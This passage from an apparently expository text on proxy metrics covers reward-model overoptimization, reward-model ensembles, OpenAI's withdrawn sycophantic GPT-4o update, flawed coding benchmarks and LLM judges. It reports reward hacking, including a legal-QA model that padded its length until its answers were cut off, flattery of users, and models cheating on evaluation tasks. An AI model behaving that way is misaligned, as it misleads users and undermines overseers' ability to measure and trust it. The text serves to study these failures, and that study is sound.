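| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and the accuracy for people who didn't. It hardly changed, so the policy mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another. The policy also benefited from the training data, in which about 55% of people had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test year. People released from 2015 to 2018 could enter the training data only if they had already returned to prison, because the others had not yet completed five years outside. The models therefore tended to overestimate risk, and any policy that lowered the scores was likely to raise accuracy. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this, and point out that any such tool will lack the same data when built. Still, a single system with a higher threshold might have done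 about as well.

The case for the policy is therefore mainly moral, and it is strongest where a mistake leads to punishment. In the nurses' programme, resolving doubt in the patient's favour would mean visiting every patient that at least one model flags. The nurses would have to visit seven of the ten patients instead of four, and they may not have time for the three extra patients.

Choosing a fairer or simpler model also sometimes means accepting a lower held-out score. When there is a structural conflict, as there may be with the ink marks on moles, no model with the desired behaviour reaches the best score. Even if the tolerance treats a difference of one percentage point in error as a tie, choosing the less accurate model means 1,000 more mistakes among 100,000 patients.

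Choosing between equally accurate models can still harm particular people. If the hospital switches from model A to model C, the overall error stays at 30%, but patient 4 gains the help she needs and patient 3 loses it. If C is fairer between groups, that may be a good reason to switch, and the hospital could explain it to patient 3, whereas it would have no such reason to give if the choice depended only on a random seed.

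"No cost" also means only that the chosen model predicts the label as accurately as the others do. If the hospital still used admissions in place of need, even a simple, even-handed model that predicted admissions as well as any other would leave the man without a car off the nurses' list.

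## Language models trained and judged by proxies

Developers of chat assistants want a language model to write good answers, but people can't read and rate every answer it writes during training. So developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. That score is a proxy for answer quality, and it can be a poor one. The reward model can also be underspecified, because its training data may not determine how it will score unfamiliar answers.

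### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x, y)$. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

If the answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second.

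Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons don't determine the level of the scores. This is harmless when a single reward model ranks answers to a single prompt, but without a fixed level, the scores of several reward models can't be combined sensibly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes the level by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

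### Raising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but it requires generating $n$ times as many answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers change the weights. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

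Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the new one, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second quantity, the KL divergence, measures drift in units called nats. Suppose the starting model answers with a bulleted list 10% of the time. A new model that does so half the time but is otherwise the same has drifted by 0.51 nats, and one that always does so has drifted by 2.3.

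The best solution to this problem has the form $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, if one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves from the starting model, but it doesn't distinguish real improvements from answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Both are penalised equally if the starting model was equally unlikely to produce them.

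### The first measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how far such optimisation can go. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the 6-billion-parameter model's score rose at first and then fell.

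Writing $d$ for the square root of the drift, they found that these formulas fitted the reference score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how quickly they wear off. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The formulas also imply that the gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's drift for best-of-$n$ and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Neither formula is derived from theory, but Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

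Bigger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so their scores could be optimised further before results got worse. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same drift, though the experiment covered only two sizes.

The popular penalty on drift raised the small reward model's score at any given amount of drift, but it did not measurably raise the reference score. Its effect was therefore much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

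The reference was also a model, so the curves describe how one model's score departs from another's. They do not measure any gap between the labels and what people want. The paper mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that reproduced those human judgements perfectly would have scored this behaviour highly.

### Later work on the curves

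Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. They judged quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers, so their reference was also a model. Correcting for length, a commonly suspected cause, changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not prevent the decline in quality, and may have made the decline worse.

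Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise $\log M$ by about 2.3, and so would justify only about 2.3 more nats of drift.

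Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, almost the same as the 99.0% explained by plain $\log M$. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. Under either fit, returns to extra data diminish steeply. The theory gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain the fall after the peak, because its constructed proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, which a real reward model doesn't. The researchers leave human preferences and full training of the language model to future work.

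### When the drift penalty fails

Selecting for high scores can gain nothing when the errors are heavy-tailed, as the theorems in an earlier section showed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty on drift doesn't solve this.

Suppose that under the starting model, the chance of an answer scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Training changes the model so that once in 1,000 prompts it writes an answer scoring above 10,000, and otherwise it behaves as before. The average score rises by about 10. If $a$ is the new chance of such an answer and $q$ the old one, the drift is approximately

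$$a \log\frac{a}{q} = 0.001 \times \log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

Writing an answer that scores above a million once in 100,000 prompts gives the same rise with only 0.0003 nats of drift. In principle, a model can therefore gain any amount of reward with almost no drift. If the enormous scores are due to errors in the reward model, nearly every user gets the same answers as before, and the rest get answers that exploit those errors. This doesn't work with a light tail, because if the chance of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the first change would require about 10 nats of drift, and aiming for rarer, higher scores would not reduce that amount.

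Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also used a search algorithm to find text that one of the models scored unusually high. Using the best text found 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, though light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

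The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think drift and reward are more likely to grow together. But their proof that light-tailed errors are safe assumes the error is independent of the answer's quality, which they say seems false in practice. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

A bounded reward can also fail badly. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with a cap on each, and the training included a small drift penalty. Average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the share of 320 test questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7.2%.

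The model had mostly stopped giving answers. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. The instructions put the answer on the last line, so the limit cut it off as responses grew. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, while a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress. This closely matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with tokens as the scarce resource and the answer as the omitted attribute. No sensible law firm would use this reward. Sahoo and Shenk also didn't repeat the test with a higher limit, so they can't say whether the model had learned to avoid committing itself as well.

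### Reward models that agree until someone optimises them

Eisenstein and colleagues, who include D'Amour and Heller, asked whether the comparisons determine the reward model. Similarly to the BERT experiments, they pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models for each of three sizes and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helping users in conversation, and keeping news summaries faithful to their sources.

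The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest versions chose the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the conversation tasks.

Some disagreement between reward models is unavoidable, because many answers are about equally good and any noisy model overrates the answer it scores highest. But reward models from the same pretraining run as the one used to choose the answers also scored them highly, while those from other runs scored them significantly lower. Much of the error therefore came from pretraining, before the models were trained on human preferences.

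Both failures occur together in RLHF. In the hospital example, an outside event, the takeover of a clinic, caused the shift that exposed the difference between models A and B. In RLHF, training itself causes the shift by moving the language model towards answers unlike those that people compared. Agreement between the reward models fell as training went on, and it fell most when the drift penalty was weak. The random seed determined which errors a reward model had, and optimisation carried those errors into the language model's behaviour.

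### Why shared errors survive averaging

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps when the models err in different ways. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five, using best-of-$n$ sampling on the Reddit task. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. Under RLHF, the larger model's score sometimes fell as training continued. This happened most with single reward models and least with separately pretrained groups.

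The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their faults. A second judge, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, also rated groups as better, but under RLHF its ratings showed more cases where further training made the answers worse.

To see what averaging can't do, split each reward model's error into a part $s$ that all of them share and a part $e_m$ that differs independently between them. The error of an average of $M$ models has variance

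$$\text{Var}(s) + \frac{\text{Var}(e)}{M}.$$

If the shared error $s$ and each model's own error both have a variance of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.6, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 0.5. Optimisation then favours answers for which $s$ is large. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their average. This doesn't help either, because if all five models overrate lists by the same amount, the standard deviation doesn't change.

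They found such errors on every task. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format, but after training against a group of reward models, about half of the model's answers did. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training doubled the length of the model's summaries. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer places for errors.

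The reward models agreed because they had all learned similar patterns from the same data and extrapolated them in the same way. Earlier research had found that groups of models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but are overconfident far from their training data, and optimisation pushes the language model's outputs far from that data.

Pretraining each reward model separately takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ways to get varied models with less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes attempts to do this by putting several scoring layers on one shared network, fine-tuning small sets of added weights, or averaging the weights of several reward models. These methods can reduce the compute needed, but reward models built on the same pretrained network share any errors they inherit from it.

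### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. The next day, it began restoring the old version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

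OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, so it has to choose weights for them, as Facebook did for likes and comments. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

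Testing new reward signals separately can easily miss their combined effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.25 points higher. Adding either new signal leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.15 points, but adding both puts it behind by 0.1.

The update then did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, a signal that had helped cause the fault. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

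OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback. This fits the longer account, since a rating records how someone feels about one answer, not whether a month of such answers was good for them. The main facts are hard to dispute because they are unflattering to the company, but OpenAI published no measurements of how much each signal contributed, and it presented its explanation as an early assessment.

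OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to block a release based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. This resembles Thomas and Uminsky's advice to combine metrics with qualitative accounts. The testers had noticed a problem that no metric covered, but nobody knows how many good updates testers would have blocked over similar misgivings.

### Benchmarks as proxies for ability

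Developers also use proxies to measure what a finished model can do. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model passes a problem if its code passes the problem's tests. OpenAI helped select the problems in 2024 but stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

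The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required the code to be written in a particular way and so rejected other solutions that worked.

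Since OpenAI picked problems that were hard for a model, 59.4% overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of those could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, three points above the best one then reported. Small differences between leading models' scores would then be weak evidence of differences in ability. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the solutions, which breaks the requirement that test data be independent of the model. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its entry, *SWE-bench Verified*.

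OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark also, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A harder benchmark needs the same checks as the one it replaces, and these checks matter more as scores rise, because broken tasks make up a growing share of the failures.

Even when the tasks in an evaluation are sound, evaluators must decide what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model cheats on some tasks, for example by finding the expected answers instead of working them out, the estimate depends on whether those attempts are counted as successes, counted as failures or excluded. Counting them as failures suits someone who wants to know how much honest work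 the model will do, but someone worried about what it could do by any means might reasonably count them differently. Running the tasks again can't settle which definition to use, because the choice depends on what the estimate is for.

### Whether automated judges predict results

Companies increasingly use one language model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers usually check such judges by comparing their grades with human ratings. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model's grades with whether customers paid. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 60 sales conversations on seven qualities. The conversations were between human staff at a Chinese matchmaking company and parents who wanted to find partners for their adult children.

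The overall grade had a correlation of 0.27 with a sale. The correlation was 0.37 for finding out what the parents needed, 0.35 for good pacing, and 0.02 for remembering earlier details. Weighting all the qualities about equally therefore diluted the ones that were related to sales. When the researchers adjusted the weights to fit the results, the correlation rose to 0.35, but they measured this on the same 60 conversations they had used to adjust the weights.

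With so few conversations, the 95% range is about 0.02 to 0.5 for the overall grade and about 0.1 to 0.6 for the best single quality, so the ordering of the two could be due to chance. An even smaller pilot, with 14 conversations, had seemed to show that better grades went with fewer sales, but it mixed conversations by AI agents with successful ones by human staff. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers looked only at human staff. Chen and colleagues call their work exploratory and say their results concern the choice of qualities and weights rather than the judge's accuracy.

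The study is still a useful example for other companies because it checks the grades against sales, an outcome outside the conversation. But a sale is itself only a proxy. If the company's goal is to find good partners for people, a judge that predicted payment perfectly could still give high grades to conversations that pressure anxious parents.

### What prompts leave unstated

People who build products on a finished language model usually can't retrain it, so they describe the task in a prompt, which can be underspecified in much the same way as a pipeline. A hospital might ask for short, accurate summaries of patients' records without saying that each drug dose must keep its units. If the current model keeps the units anyway, every test passes, but the next version may drop them while following the prompt just as closely.

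Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied prompts that leave out requirements. Models met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. But these prompts were twice as likely to get worse results when the model or wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

Writing down every requirement did not reliably help, because models struggle to follow many instructions at once and some instructions compete. Yang and colleagues did 4.8% better on average with a method that searches for a prompt while checking the individual requirements. A team therefore has to decide which requirements to state and which only to test, so that it will notice if a new model stops meeting them.

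The benchmark audits show the same problem in grading. In 18.8% of the problems OpenAI examined, the tests checked for behaviour the description didn't specify. A model could meet every stated requirement and still fail, while one that had seen the original solution could add the missing behaviour. A team that tests for unstated requirements should therefore make sure its users have those requirements, or it will select models for their ability to guess what the test's author had in mind.
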